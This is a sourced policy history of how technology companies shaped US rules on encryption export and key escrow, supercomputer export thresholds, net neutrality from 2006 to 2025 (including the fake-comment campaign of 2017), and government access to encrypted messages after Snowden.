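The government gave up on key escrow in about 1997 and lifted the limits on key length in 1999. Jarvis and Martin studied why it gave up on key escrow. More than 20 years after the events, they asked 55 people for interviews and spoke to 11, including officials, lobbyists, activists and cryptographers. They concluded that industry's objections were the main cause.

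The strongest testimony for industry's influence comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and said that officials listened to its arguments more readily than to those about privacy. Dorothy Denning, who had advised the FBI and defended Clipper, also thought industry's role may have been the largest. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel until 1994, gave a more qualified account. He doubted that academics and privacy groups could have won alone, and said that Silicon Valley and the privacy community together usually win or are at least formidable. His account offers some support for the idea that companies do better with allies unlike themselves, although he also said that Microsoft and other companies had long supported those allies for business reasons.

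Much of this pressure was inside lobbying. Bidzos and Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, spent a day planning how to overturn the rules, and Gates referred Bidzos to lobbyists who had access to people close to Clinton. Microsoft worked mainly through trade associations. None of the interviewed officials credited a particular public letter.

Industry mainly argued that foreign customers would buy encryption elsewhere. An advisory subcommittee to the President's Export Council reported in 1998 that American companies were teaming up with foreign suppliers to get around the rules. It named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies that had benefited. Baker thought that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that escrowed products would not sell. He suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish courts. But foreign governments had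 already weakened the case for escrow. The OECD did not endorse it in its 1997 principles, and the European Commission rejected it that October. Without an international system, American companies would have had to sell products whose encrypted data the US government could read, and foreign customers had no reason to accept that.

Witnesses disagree most about how much the Bernstein case contributed to the government's retreat from escrow. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote a short encryption program and sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish it. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. After Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, Patel struck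 those down too. Richard George, a senior technical official at the NSA, called the court rulings the "main driver" of the retreat. McConnell said that nobody cited the cases as a material factor in the policy papers sent to the president, all of which the Justice Department had reviewed. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar case in 1996, so officials had some reason to expect to win.

The courts matter more to the second retreat than these interviews suggest. A federal appeals court upheld Patel's decision in May 1999, four months before the administration announced the new policy. The rule of January 2000 then gave especially generous terms to publicly available source code, which Bernstein had fought over. Both facts are consistent with the government wanting to avoid a final defeat in court.

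In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a report that Congress had requested. It recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government should gradually relax export controls without eliminating them. The final policy closely resembles these recommendations. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who opposed Clipper from the start, thought the report was influential because people in Washington regarded it as independent. But the administration responded within months by offering the key-recovery bargain, and took three more years to adopt the recommendations.

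In a 2003 study that Jarvis and Martin dispute, Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued that Congress would have ended the policy if the White House had not. None of the encryption bills of the 1990s passed, and the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought Congress had little influence. But a bill backed by a majority of the House gave the administration more reason to act in 1999 than in 1997. By acting before Congress did, the administration could keep the technical review and set its terms.

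The 2000 election might also explain why the change came in 1999 and not in 2001. Gore was running for president, had championed key escrow, and needed support in Silicon Valley. According to Bidzos, Clinton told him at a Democratic fundraiser in late 1997, "I think you have the better argument", but said that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were urging caution. The election doesn't explain why the security agencies stopped resisting. Erik Wemple wrote in Washington Monthly that even the NSA had come to agree that it made no sense to control what was already available everywhere.

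The companies that opposed the export limits won. They got rid of both the key-length limit and the key-recovery condition, and the remaining reviews did not stop them from selling. Their letters and joint campaigns plausibly contributed. Officials documented the influence of industry as a whole, but they did not separate the public coalitions from Microsoft's lobbyists, and the court case and the House majority also put pressure on the government to relax the limits. Large software companies gained the most, along with encryption suppliers such as RSA, whose licensees needed foreign sales. The privacy groups obtained strong encryption for the public but not the legal guarantee in the SAFE bill.

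### Controls on fast computers

American computer makers fought a separate campaign over hardware. The government required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), because foreign militaries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and other arms. Chips kept getting faster, so any fixed limit soon covered ordinary machines. Wemple reports that when Clinton took office in January 1993, computers above 12.5 MTOPS needed a licence, which was roughly the speed of a common desktop machine. US controls on AI chips have since relied on performance thresholds too.

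Clinton had promised Silicon Valley during his campaign that he would ease the rules, and in September 1993 he raised the limit to 500 MTOPS. A news report, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, says the decision followed weeks of organised business lobbying. Kenneth Brody, who led the daily work of the panel that wrote the policy, told the Associated Press that "everyone was in there", from the major associations to individual companies. Clinton repeated his promise that month in a letter to Edward McCracken, head of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, according to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing. Critics at the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, pointed out that McCracken was also an influential campaign supporter.

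In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers by how much they concerned American officials. Companies could now sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without a licence to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included Russia and China. The limit was 2,000 for buyers with military links. Licences for computer exports fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

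The government's justification came largely from a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already so widespread that nobody could control them. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study also did not assess how countries of concern could use the machines, though this was part of the assignment, and the administration had made no threat analysis of its own. GAO's inquiries suggested that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to those of the United States.

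By 1997, 17 computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Congress wanted tighter rules. CCIA's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997) urged members of Congress to reject an amendment that would bring back controls on fast computers. But the defence law that Congress passed that November required exporters to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave agencies ten days to object. It also required the president to justify any later increase in the threshold. The companies had won looser controls from the administration, then lost some of those gains in Congress once newspapers and legislators were paying attention.

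They answered with a coalition, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), whose members included Apple, Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Sun and Unisys, as well as five trade associations. According to CCIA (1999), 14 industry executives and CCIA's president asked Clinton in March 1999 to raise the thresholds. The signatories, who included the heads of IBM, Sun and Hewlett-Packard, praised his earlier increases and argued that foreign makers sold competing machines and that technology had advanced since 1996. On 1 July Clinton (1999) announced an increase and gave much the same reasons, saying that ordinary business computers would soon exceed the old limits, that European and Asian companies could make them too, and that the controls "would hurt U.S. exports without benefiting our national security".

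The government then repeatedly raised the level at which exporters had to notify officials of sales to third-tier countries, from 2,000 MTOPS to 6,500 in 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 that August and 85,000 in January 2001. CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal* called the February increase "only a short-term fix". In August CCRE used the same phrase again and asked for another increase.

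GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's two reports that year covered only some of the military uses of the computers newly freed from the controls and did not say how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) reached a similar conclusion about the increase to 85,000 MTOPS. But the 2000 report also weakened the case for the controls themselves. It found that engineers could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that performed at up to 70,000 MTOPS, so limits on individual machines could not keep that much computing power from a determined government. The companies were partly right that the rule was failing, though their evidence about foreign competitors was poor.

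The clearest record of influence comes from the next increase. In August 2001 the coalition wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher threshold, and in January 2002 President Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) states that the government began this revision "in response to a letter" from the coalition. Officials said industry representatives had told them that servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. The president's report named ten companies that would make these servers, but when GAO contacted the companies, it found that only one was doing so. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and officials said industry had made its case informally.

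The one company was Unisys, whose chief executive had been co-chairman of the coalition in 2000. Its advantage was probably modest, because demand was small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. American makers as a group gained more from having looser rules than other countries. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, still had a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS, so their companies needed licences for sales that Americans could make freely.

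The Commerce Department rejected GAO's audit and said that its review had been thorough and had included an analysis of the world market, but it did not give GAO documents showing that analysis. The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but maintained that clustering had made control impossible. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters did not match a single fast computer, so the agencies disagreed about the best argument for the policy.

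The computer coalition won, since the government raised the export limit every time its members asked after 1998. Its influence is documented for the 2002 increase, which auditors traced to a 2001 letter. The letter worked because officials accepted its technical claims without checking them. The coalition's influence on the 1999 increase is plausible, because the government's reasons matched the coalition's and the timing fits, but Clinton had been raising these limits since 1993 and would probably have done so again anyway.

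## Net neutrality, 2006 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking it, slowing it down or giving priority to anyone who pays. The issue split the technology industry, and companies signed letters on both sides for more than a decade. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks, has adopted neutrality rules three times since 2010. It repealed one set itself, and courts threw out most or all of the other two.

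### Why network operators and internet companies disagreed

Operators such as AT&T, Verizon and Comcast build the cables and masts that carry internet traffic, and charge subscribers for access. In the mid-2000s some of them also wanted to charge websites. Ed Whitacre, head of the telephone company SBC, which soon renamed itself AT&T, complained in 2005 that companies like Google wanted to use his pipes for free. The operators argued that the sites generating the most traffic should pay more (Pew Research Center, 2006).

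Internet companies saw these fees as a charge for reaching their own customers. Operators also sold television and telephone services, so they had a reason to hinder online video and internet calls. Amazon's Paul Misener told a House hearing in 2006 that the phone and cable companies had the market power, the technology and the legal permission to control what their customers could reach, according to InternetNews' *'Clear And Present Danger' For Telecom Reform Bill* (2006). Internet access and online services are complements, in Stigler's sense, so each side stood to gain from a rule that held down the other's price.

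The legal dispute was about how to classify broadband. Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC regulate a service as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on reasonable terms, such as a telephone company. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was a lightly regulated "information service". In 2005, after the Supreme Court had accepted that reading, the FCC gave the telephone companies' broadband the same status. It also published four nonbinding principles about users' freedom online.

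### The rival coalitions of 2006

Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was drafting a telecommunications bill that would make it easier for telephone companies to sell television. On 1 March 2006, 64 organisations asked his committee to protect the open internet, in a letter reprinted in Public Knowledge's *Net Neutrality Letters* (2006). Four weeks later Amazon, eBay, Google, IAC, Microsoft and Yahoo wrote to Barton on their own. The bill's neutrality clause let the FCC punish individual breaches of its four principles but barred it from writing rules. The companies' chief executives then asked Congress to tighten the clause, according to *Amazon.com, Google, Microsoft, eBay, Yahoo, Interactive CEOs Call for Changes* (2006), from Ed Markey's office.

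The companies then campaigned publicly under the name It's Our Net. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, asked users to phone their representatives, and eBay's Meg Whitman emailed a million customers, as eWeek's *Google Enlists Its Own for Net Neutrality Fight* reported. A separate campaign, Save the Internet, brought together the left-wing group MoveOn and the Christian Coalition.

The operators backed a group called Hands Off the Internet, whose co-chairman, Mike McCurry, had been President Clinton's press secretary. Consumer groups called it a fake grassroots organisation and cited estimates that the telephone companies were spending $1 million a week on television advertising in Washington. Conservative groups also wrote letters, including one in which FreedomWorks (2006) told House members that neutrality legislation would begin government regulation of the internet.

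In June the House voted 269 to 152 against an amendment by Markey, a Democrat, that would have banned discrimination, and then passed the bill. A similar amendment failed on an 11–11 tie in a Senate committee. The Senate bill never reached the floor because its sponsor could not find the 60 votes he needed to overcome the supporters of net neutrality. The internet companies did not get the rule they had asked for, but they helped block a bill the telephone companies wanted. That December AT&T accepted a two-year neutrality obligation in exchange for the FCC's approval of its merger with BellSouth. Two Democratic commissioners had the votes to hold up the merger, which gave them more leverage than any letter had.

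### The Google-Verizon proposal and the 2010 order

President Obama's first FCC chairman, Julius Genachowski, proposed neutrality rules in October 2009 and planned to apply them to mobile as well as fixed networks. The heads of Google, Facebook, Amazon and other internet companies praised him in a letter sent through the Open Internet Coalition, according to CRN's *Google, Facebook, Amazon Chiefs Come Out Swinging Against Net Neutrality Foes*. In April 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to police Comcast's interference with file-sharing. Genachowski then suggested a mild version of Title II, and members of both parties in Congress objected.

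The FCC also held private talks with the companies' lobbyists and ended them in early August. Days later, Google and Verizon published a joint proposal for a law (Brown, 2010, *Google, Verizon Net Neutrality Plan Exempts Wireless*). Google had helped lead the 2006 campaign against the operators, and Verizon was selling phones that ran Google's Android software. In *Facts about our network neutrality* (2010), Google denied that the plan had any connection with Android, called it "a policy proposal – not a business deal", and noted that the two companies had been working together on the issue since October 2009.

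The FCC adopted its order on 21 December. The table compares it with Google and Verizon's *Verizon-Google Legislative Framework Proposal*.

| Issue | Google and Verizon, August 2010 | FCC order, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking on fixed networks | Ban on blocking lawful content, applications, services and harmless devices | The same ban |
| Discrimination on fixed networks | Ban on "undue" discrimination that does meaningful harm to competition or users | Ban on "unreasonable" discrimination, with no separate test of harm |
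| Paid priority on fixed networks | Presumption against it, which an operator could rebut | No outright ban, but a warning that it would probably fail the discrimination test |
| Specialised services sold over the same line | Freedom to offer them, including with priority | Freedom to offer them, with FCC monitoring for evasion |
| Mobile networks | Disclosure of practices only | Disclosure, plus a ban on blocking websites or applications that compete with the operator's voice or video calls |
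| Enforcement | FCC decides individual complaints and cannot write rules | FCC writes the rules and enforces them |

The companies' proposal and the FCC's order agree most closely on the points that mattered most to operators. Both exempt mobile networks from the ban on discrimination and allow operators to sell specialised services. On 1 September, three weeks after the proposal, the FCC asked for further comments on just these two subjects. Its final mobile rule was much weaker than the one Genachowski had proposed the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Net Neutrality Rules* (2010) interprets the order as requiring an operator to justify a paid-priority deal if it faces a complaint, which is close to the presumption in the companies' proposal.

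The FCC took its mobile rule almost word for word from a draft bill that Henry Waxman, a senior House Democrat, circulated in September. The bill would have stopped mobile operators from blocking lawful websites or applications that competed with their voice and video services, but Waxman dropped it when Republicans declined to support it. Google and Verizon had suggested no such protection. They seem to have shown that a leading internet company would accept weak rules for mobile, which made it easier for Democrats to accept them too and gave Genachowski less reason to fight the operators.

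The FCC also faced other pressures in the same direction. The appeals court had made any ambitious rule legally risky, Congress had resisted Title II, and Republicans won the House in November. AT&T and the cable companies were also negotiating with the FCC in private. Google and Verizon got part of what they wanted, and there is plausible evidence that they influenced the outcome. Mobile operators gained the most, including AT&T, which had not signed.

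Verizon sued to overturn the order anyway. In January 2014 an appeals court struck down the blocking and discrimination rules, leaving only the duty of disclosure, because the rules treated operators as common carriers while the FCC still classified broadband as an information service. But the court accepted that the FCC had some power over broadband under section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires it to encourage the spread of broadband. A future chairman could use that weaker power, which allowed some individual bargaining between operators and websites, or reclassify broadband under Title II.

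### Three letters in 2014

Tom Wheeler, Genachowski's successor, first chose to base new rules on section 706. In April the press reported that he would let operators charge websites for priority if the terms were "commercially reasonable". On 7 May roughly 150 internet companies wrote to the FCC that this would be "a grave threat to the Internet". The signatories ranged from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Netflix to firms with a handful of employees.

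They asked for rules that would protect users and internet companies from blocking, discrimination and paid priority, on mobile networks as well as fixed ones. They also wanted low regulatory costs and a more transparent market. They did not mention Title II. At the time, Benton's *Google, Netflix lead nearly 150 tech companies in protest* described their request as one for stricter neutrality rules. Later accounts that say the letter demanded Title II are wrong, although the January ruling had left few other ways to grant the request.

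The omission probably helped to attract the big names. Engine, a lobbying group for start-ups, and the Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme, filed the letter together, according to Engine's *Letter From Startups to FCC on Net Neutrality*. Marvin Ammori, a lawyer who advised the start-ups, said they had organised it without any large companies until the last day or two, according to *Amazon, Microsoft ask FCC to maintain Net Neutrality*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The companies agreed on what operators should not do but not on which law should stop them, and some signatories went further in their own filings. Kickstarter called Title II "the obvious legal path", and Etsy urged the FCC to consider it, in extracts that the Stanford center collected.

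Six days later the operators replied with a letter from 28 chief executives, reproduced in Broadband for America's *Nation's Top Broadband Internet CEOs Urge FCC To Protect Open Internet* (2014). The signers included the heads of AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and Time Warner Cable, as well as four trade associations. They said they supported an open internet, and their one specific request was that the FCC reject Title II. They argued that it would give the agency power over prices and terms of service, and discourage the industry's investment of more than $60 billion a year. They also argued that Title II would not ban paid priority, since telephone companies had long been able to offer different prices for different quality. This was a fair legal point, since the FCC needed a separate rule to ban paid priority even after it reclassified broadband.

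The Senate's Republican leaders wrote to Wheeler on the same day to oppose Title II, according to John Thune's office (2014). So the operators had Republican leaders' support from the start, but the FCC had a Democratic majority.

On 10 December, 60 makers of network equipment and other technology, including Cisco, Intel, IBM, Qualcomm, Ericsson and Corning, sent a letter to the leaders of Congress and all five FCC commissioners. They expressed "strong opposition" to Title II because they expected operators to spend less on networks, and therefore on the signatories' products. Their main evidence, in the text published by TIA (2014), the equipment makers' trade association, was an estimate that certain operators might invest between $28.1 billion and $45.4 billion less over five years. The estimate came from a study that USTelecom, one of the operators' associations, had submitted to the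 FCC. The presidents of USTelecom and TIA had both signed the chief executives' letter.

The equipment makers that signed the letter against Title II depended on network operators for sales and used the operators' figures, so their signatures carried less independent weight than they might have, even though these companies would not profit directly from charging Netflix for priority. Their letter also came a month after President Obama endorsed Title II, when FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler was already working on some version of it. Because Microsoft and Amazon had signed against paid priority and IBM and Intel signed against Title II, legislators could no longer cite a single technology industry position.

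### What moved the FCC in 2015

Wheeler revised his draft in the days after the internet companies' letter. In the version published for comment on 15 May, the FCC asked whether to ban paid priority outright and whether Title II would be a better legal basis for the rules, but it kept the section 706 approach and the "commercially reasonable" test. The letter may have helped to get those questions added, though advocacy groups and other Democrats were also attacking the draft.

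The public response grew over the summer. In *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere*, Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016) traced the links between about 15,600 online stories about net neutrality from January to November 2014. Among the 30 most-linked stories, those they coded as favouring net neutrality received about eight times as many links as those coded as opposing it. The comedian John Oliver's broadcast of 1 June was the most linked.

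A report in The Verge on the letter from a "huge coalition" led by Amazon and Microsoft received 39,775 clicks through Bitly, the third-highest total in the data. That was more than the White House petition on net neutrality received, but far fewer than the 204,678 for a comedy video. Bitly did not count YouTube views, so the comparison leaves out Oliver's YouTube audience. A blog post in March by Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, attracted more links than any other company statement. Comcast, AT&T and Verizon appeared mostly in stories that criticised them or reported their views neutrally.

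Campaign groups used this attention to generate comments. The Sunlight Foundation found that five campaigns accounted for almost half of the 800,000 comments in the first round. On 10 September more than 40,000 websites displayed loading symbols to suggest a slower internet, and the organisers counted over 2 million emails and 300,000 phone calls to officials. In the second round 60% of comments opposed neutrality rules, and nearly all of these were form letters from one group, American Commitment. Reporters mostly ignored that majority and, like Wheeler and Obama, focused on the total number of comments.

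On 10 November 2014 Obama publicly asked the FCC to reclassify broadband under Title II and ban paid priority. The FCC voted three to two to do both on 26 February 2015. *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), the FCC's order, also banned blocking and throttling (deliberate slowing). All three bans covered both fixed and mobile networks.

Faris and colleagues conclude that online mobilisation was decisive, because it was the only important thing that changed between Wheeler's proposal in May and Obama's statement in November. They can rule out the court's decision as the cause because it came before the proposal. It is harder to rule out the November elections, in which Republicans won the Senate and Obama lost any realistic hope of getting a law through Congress. Faris and colleagues say the elections' influence is hard to judge from public information. Their data also leave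 out private meetings, which mattered according to several accounts.

The Wall Street Journal reported that two White House aides, R. David Edelman and Tom Power, had held dozens of meetings on the question. Etsy, Kickstarter and Tumblr told the aides that small companies needed utility-style rules, according to a passage of the report quoted in AVC's *Startups Matter In DC* (2015). Faris and colleagues cite the same report as saying that Google's Schmidt had urged the White House to side with the big companies, although Google had signed the May letter. A company could thus sign a letter opposing paid priority and still privately resist the most reliable way of banning it.

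Wheeler testified under oath in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FCC: Process and Transparency* (2015) that he had begun to explore Title II over the summer of 2014, after he came to fear that a later commission might read "commercially reasonable" as reasonable for operators instead of consumers. He denied receiving secret instructions but agreed that Obama's statement had affected the debate and "put wind in the sails" of supporters. He also considered it important that the capital markets had not reacted, which he attributed to Obama's opposition to price regulation. However, shares in several cable companies had fallen on the day Obama spoke.

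His critics did not accept this. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said internal emails suggested that Obama's statement had surprised FCC staff, who had been working on a hybrid plan. A later report by Senator Ron Johnson, described in Next TV's *GOP: Obama Rolled FCC on Title II*, accused the White House of undue influence. Techdirt's *Shocker* (2017) replied that presidents of both parties had long pressed the FCC on policy. The public letter, which was six months old when Obama spoke, has only a small role in either account. If the White House did push Wheeler into full Title II, the private meetings with start-ups become more important relative to that letter.

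In 2015 the FCC adopted the three bans the internet companies had asked for, on both fixed and mobile networks. Their letter plausibly influenced the decision, but Wheeler did not credit it. He credited start-ups in general, along with consumers, investors, legislators and the 4 million comments. Small online companies gained most, because they could not have afforded to pay for priority. The network companies Level 3 and Cogent, which had also signed, gained from a provision the letter did not mention. It let the FCC hear complaints about the points where networks connect, and both companies were in dispute with large operators over these connections.

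The operators and equipment makers failed to stop the order, but their warnings about investment plausibly softened it. Wheeler testified that the effect on investment was a key consideration, and the FCC chose not to regulate prices. An appeals court upheld the order in June 2016.

### The 2017 repeal and the fake comments

President Trump made Ajit Pai chairman of the FCC in January 2017. Pai, a former Verizon lawyer, had voted against the 2015 order, and in May he proposed to repeal it. More than 800 start-ups and investors had already written to ask him to keep the rules. On 12 July over 50,000 websites joined a day of protest that Fight for the Future, Demand Progress and Free Press had organised. In late November more than 200 companies, including Airbnb, Reddit and Twitter, asked the FCC to drop the plan. The commission repealed the rules on 14 December by three votes to two.

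By 2017 the largest companies had less to lose. Hastings said in May that neutrality no longer mattered much to Netflix because it had become big enough to get the deals it wanted. A large service can even benefit when access to customers becomes expensive for smaller ones, as in the models of firms that welcome a fixed cost. But the internet industry made many clear requests that year, and enthusiasm from Netflix would hardly have changed three Republican votes.

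The FCC received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation that took years, the New York attorney general's office concluded in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the largest broadband companies had funded through Broadband for America, the group that had published the chief executives' letter in 2014. The campaign spent $4.2 million on the comments and on messages to Congress. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but most copied names and addresses from old marketing data or fabricated people's consent.

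According to the investigators, the planners wanted to give Pai "cover" for the repeal by making it look popular. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but said the companies had ignored serious warning signs. Several of the contractors later paid penalties.

A further 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality under invented names. One 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. The raw totals were therefore not a reliable measure of opinion on either side. In 2018, Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, tried to isolate the comments that people had written themselves. Of the roughly 800,000 he identified, 99.7% opposed the repeal.

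These comments probably had no more effect on the decision than the fake ones did. Pai's FCC said it had relied on the substance of comments, not their number, and the decision followed a change in the commission's majority. The internet companies lost in 2017, and there is no evidence that they influenced the outcome. The operators got what they had asked for in 2014. Their influence is plausible at most, because although the repeal order repeated their argument that Title II had reduced investment, Pai already held that view before he became chairman.

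### Majorities, courts and the laws that remain

President Biden asked the FCC to restore the rules in July 2021, but the commission was split two to two until the Senate confirmed a third Democrat in September 2023. In April 2024 the FCC reclassified broadband under Title II again and brought back the 2015 bans.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court in Ohio, no longer required to defer to the FCC, ruled that broadband is an information service, so the FCC cannot regulate it under Title II. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules announced in August 2025 that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court.

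| Decision | FCC vote | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010: limited rules without Title II | 3–2, Democratic majority | Struck down the main rules in January 2014 |
| February 2015: Title II and full bans | 3–2, Democratic majority | Upheld them in June 2016 |
| December 2017: repeal | 3–2, Republican majority | Upheld most of it in October 2019 |
| April 2024: Title II and full bans again | 3–2, Democratic majority | Struck them down in January 2025 |

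Every vote followed party lines, so the president's party is enough to predict whether the FCC would adopt rules or repeal them. It does not explain why a Democratic majority adopted weak rules in 2010 and strong ones in 2015. By 2015, a 2014 court ruling had ruled out the earlier compromise, and a large public campaign had made Title II politically safer for Democrats. Companies had the best chance of affecting the result in 2010 and 2015. After 2017 no coalition letter could have changed the vote, and after 2024 judges made the decision.

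The operators' victory in 2017 unexpectedly left them subject to state laws. Pai's order was also meant to preempt, or override, state laws on net neutrality. In 2019 the appeals court that upheld the repeal rejected this part, reasoning that the FCC could not give up its authority over broadband and still forbid the states to regulate it. Washington State had already passed a neutrality law in 2018, and California followed with a stricter one, which also bars operators from accepting payment to exempt services from customers' data limits. The operators sued California, failed to get the law suspended, and dropped the case in 2022. Oregon, Vermont and several other states have narrower measures, mostly conditions on state contracts.

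New York went further and required operators to offer broadband to low-income households from $15 a month. A federal appeals court allowed this in 2024 because the FCC had abandoned Title II in 2017, and the law took effect in January 2025. The chief executives' 2014 letter had listed rate regulation among the dangers of Title II, but the FCC never used Title II to set their rates.

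## Government access to encrypted messages, 2013 to 2026

The disputes of the 1990s ended without a law on whether companies must keep a way for the police to read customers' messages. The question returned after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, had copied. According to the documents, the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining foreigners' messages from US internet companies.

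Companies then needed to reassure their customers, and more of them adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Serving a warrant on the company that carries the message therefore produces little. Apple and Google also began encrypting the contents of phones in a way that they could not reverse themselves.

### The surveillance reform letter of 2013

On 9 December 2013 AOL, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo wrote to President Obama and Congress (Microsoft, *Tech Company Coalition Supports Global Surveillance Principles*, 2013). They asked for surveillance to be clearly limited by law and subject to independent oversight, a request that almost any reform would have satisfied. Their coalition, Reform Government Surveillance, also published five principles, which a commentary in Benton's *The Internet spying debate begins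 in earnest* (2013) called "hardly radical". Congress passed its main response, the USA FREEDOM Act, in June 2015.

| What the companies wanted | What the USA FREEDOM Act did |
|---|---|
| Limits on collecting users' data, including an end to bulk collection | Ended bulk collection of phone and other business records in the United States, but left alone the programme that obtains foreigners' messages from internet companies |
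| Independent oversight by courts | Let the secret surveillance court call on outside experts, and required the government to publish its significant rulings or a summary |
| Transparency about government demands | Let companies publish approximate numbers of the orders they received |
| Free movement of data across borders | Nothing |
| Agreement between governments whose demands conflict | Nothing |

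The coalition's clearest intervention came in May 2014, when House leaders loosened the bill's definition of what the government could search for. Reform Government Surveillance said it could not support a bill that might still allow bulk collection of internet data. The Senate's sponsors wrote a tighter definition, which the companies endorsed. But civil-liberties groups had also objected to the House wording, and Obama's review group had recommended changes to the phone programme days after the companies' first letter. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal, and the provision behind it was about to expire. The companies got part of what they wanted, and they plausibly influenced the outcome.

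The companies had a commercial interest in the reform. Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, said, "People won't use technology they don't trust." In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, forecast that US cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. The forecast was based partly on a survey of customers' intentions and did not measure actual losses. The Act let the companies show customers roughly how few accounts the government had asked about, and strong encryption became a selling point. Their principles placed no limits on the data companies collect for themselves.

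### The letter to President Obama in 2015

In October 2014, a month after Apple announced that it would no longer be able to unlock its newest phones, FBI Director James Comey said he was "focused on trying to get the law changed". He wanted companies to have to unlock data when the police had a warrant.

New America's Open Technology Institute organised a reply, as it describes in *Massive Coalition of Security Experts, Tech Companies and Privacy Advocates Presses Obama* (2015). The copy of the letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2015) lists 37 civil-society groups, 48 companies and trade associations, and 58 experts. Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft signed, but Amazon, IBM, AT&T and Verizon did not. The experts included Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip. Three of the five members of Obama's review group also signed, according to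 *Apple and Google sign letter urging Obama to support encryption*.

The signatories of this letter urged Obama to reject any proposal that US companies deliberately weaken the security of their products. They argued that criminals and foreign spies could exploit any weakness built in for the police, and that customers, including many of the criminals the government was worried about, would buy foreign products instead. They also argued that other governments would then demand the same access, and that the United States would have "little room to object".

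The argument about customers most directly concerned the companies' revenue. CCIA, a trade association that had also campaigned in the 1990s, issued its own statement supporting encryption partly as a way to maintain users' trust in technology (CCIA, 2015).

Comey and Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates testified to the Senate seven weeks later. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript (2015), a senator summarised Comey as warning that Islamic State recruited Americans in public and then moved them to encrypted services the FBI could not monitor even with a court order. Yates called data that the authorities could not access a "real national security problem", according to *US warns encryption hampering anti-terror fight* (2015), but she now preferred working with individual companies to seeking one law for all of them.

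### What the White House papers show

In July 2015 National Security Council staff drafted a paper on the options for senior officials. Obama could publicly rule out a law on access to encrypted messages, say that he was not seeking one for now, or remain undecided. The press published the paper in September, and Baker's *WashPo* (2015), a post to a cryptography mailing list, contains a transcription.

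Staff had dropped another option, encouraging legislation, because nobody thought it realistic, according to The Washington Post's *Obama faces growing momentum to support widespread encryption* (2015). Officials at the economic and trade agencies had pressed for the option of ruling out a law because, like the companies, they worried about the reputation of US firms abroad.

The staff predicted how "industry and civil society", which they treated as a single group, would react to each option. If Obama ruled out a law, they expected strong support and the end of the companies' "most consistent grievance". If he only deferred one, they expected both groups to consider this "a solid win", and they listed as an advantage that it "responds to a key ask from industry". They warned that if he stayed undecided, companies might lobby harder and stop attending meetings.

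Officials weighed industry's support. They also wanted voluntary cooperation in return for a clear statement against legislation, because some companies had told them they would not cooperate without one. The staff were not confident that this would work, since no provider had offered to change its systems even if the government gave up on a law.

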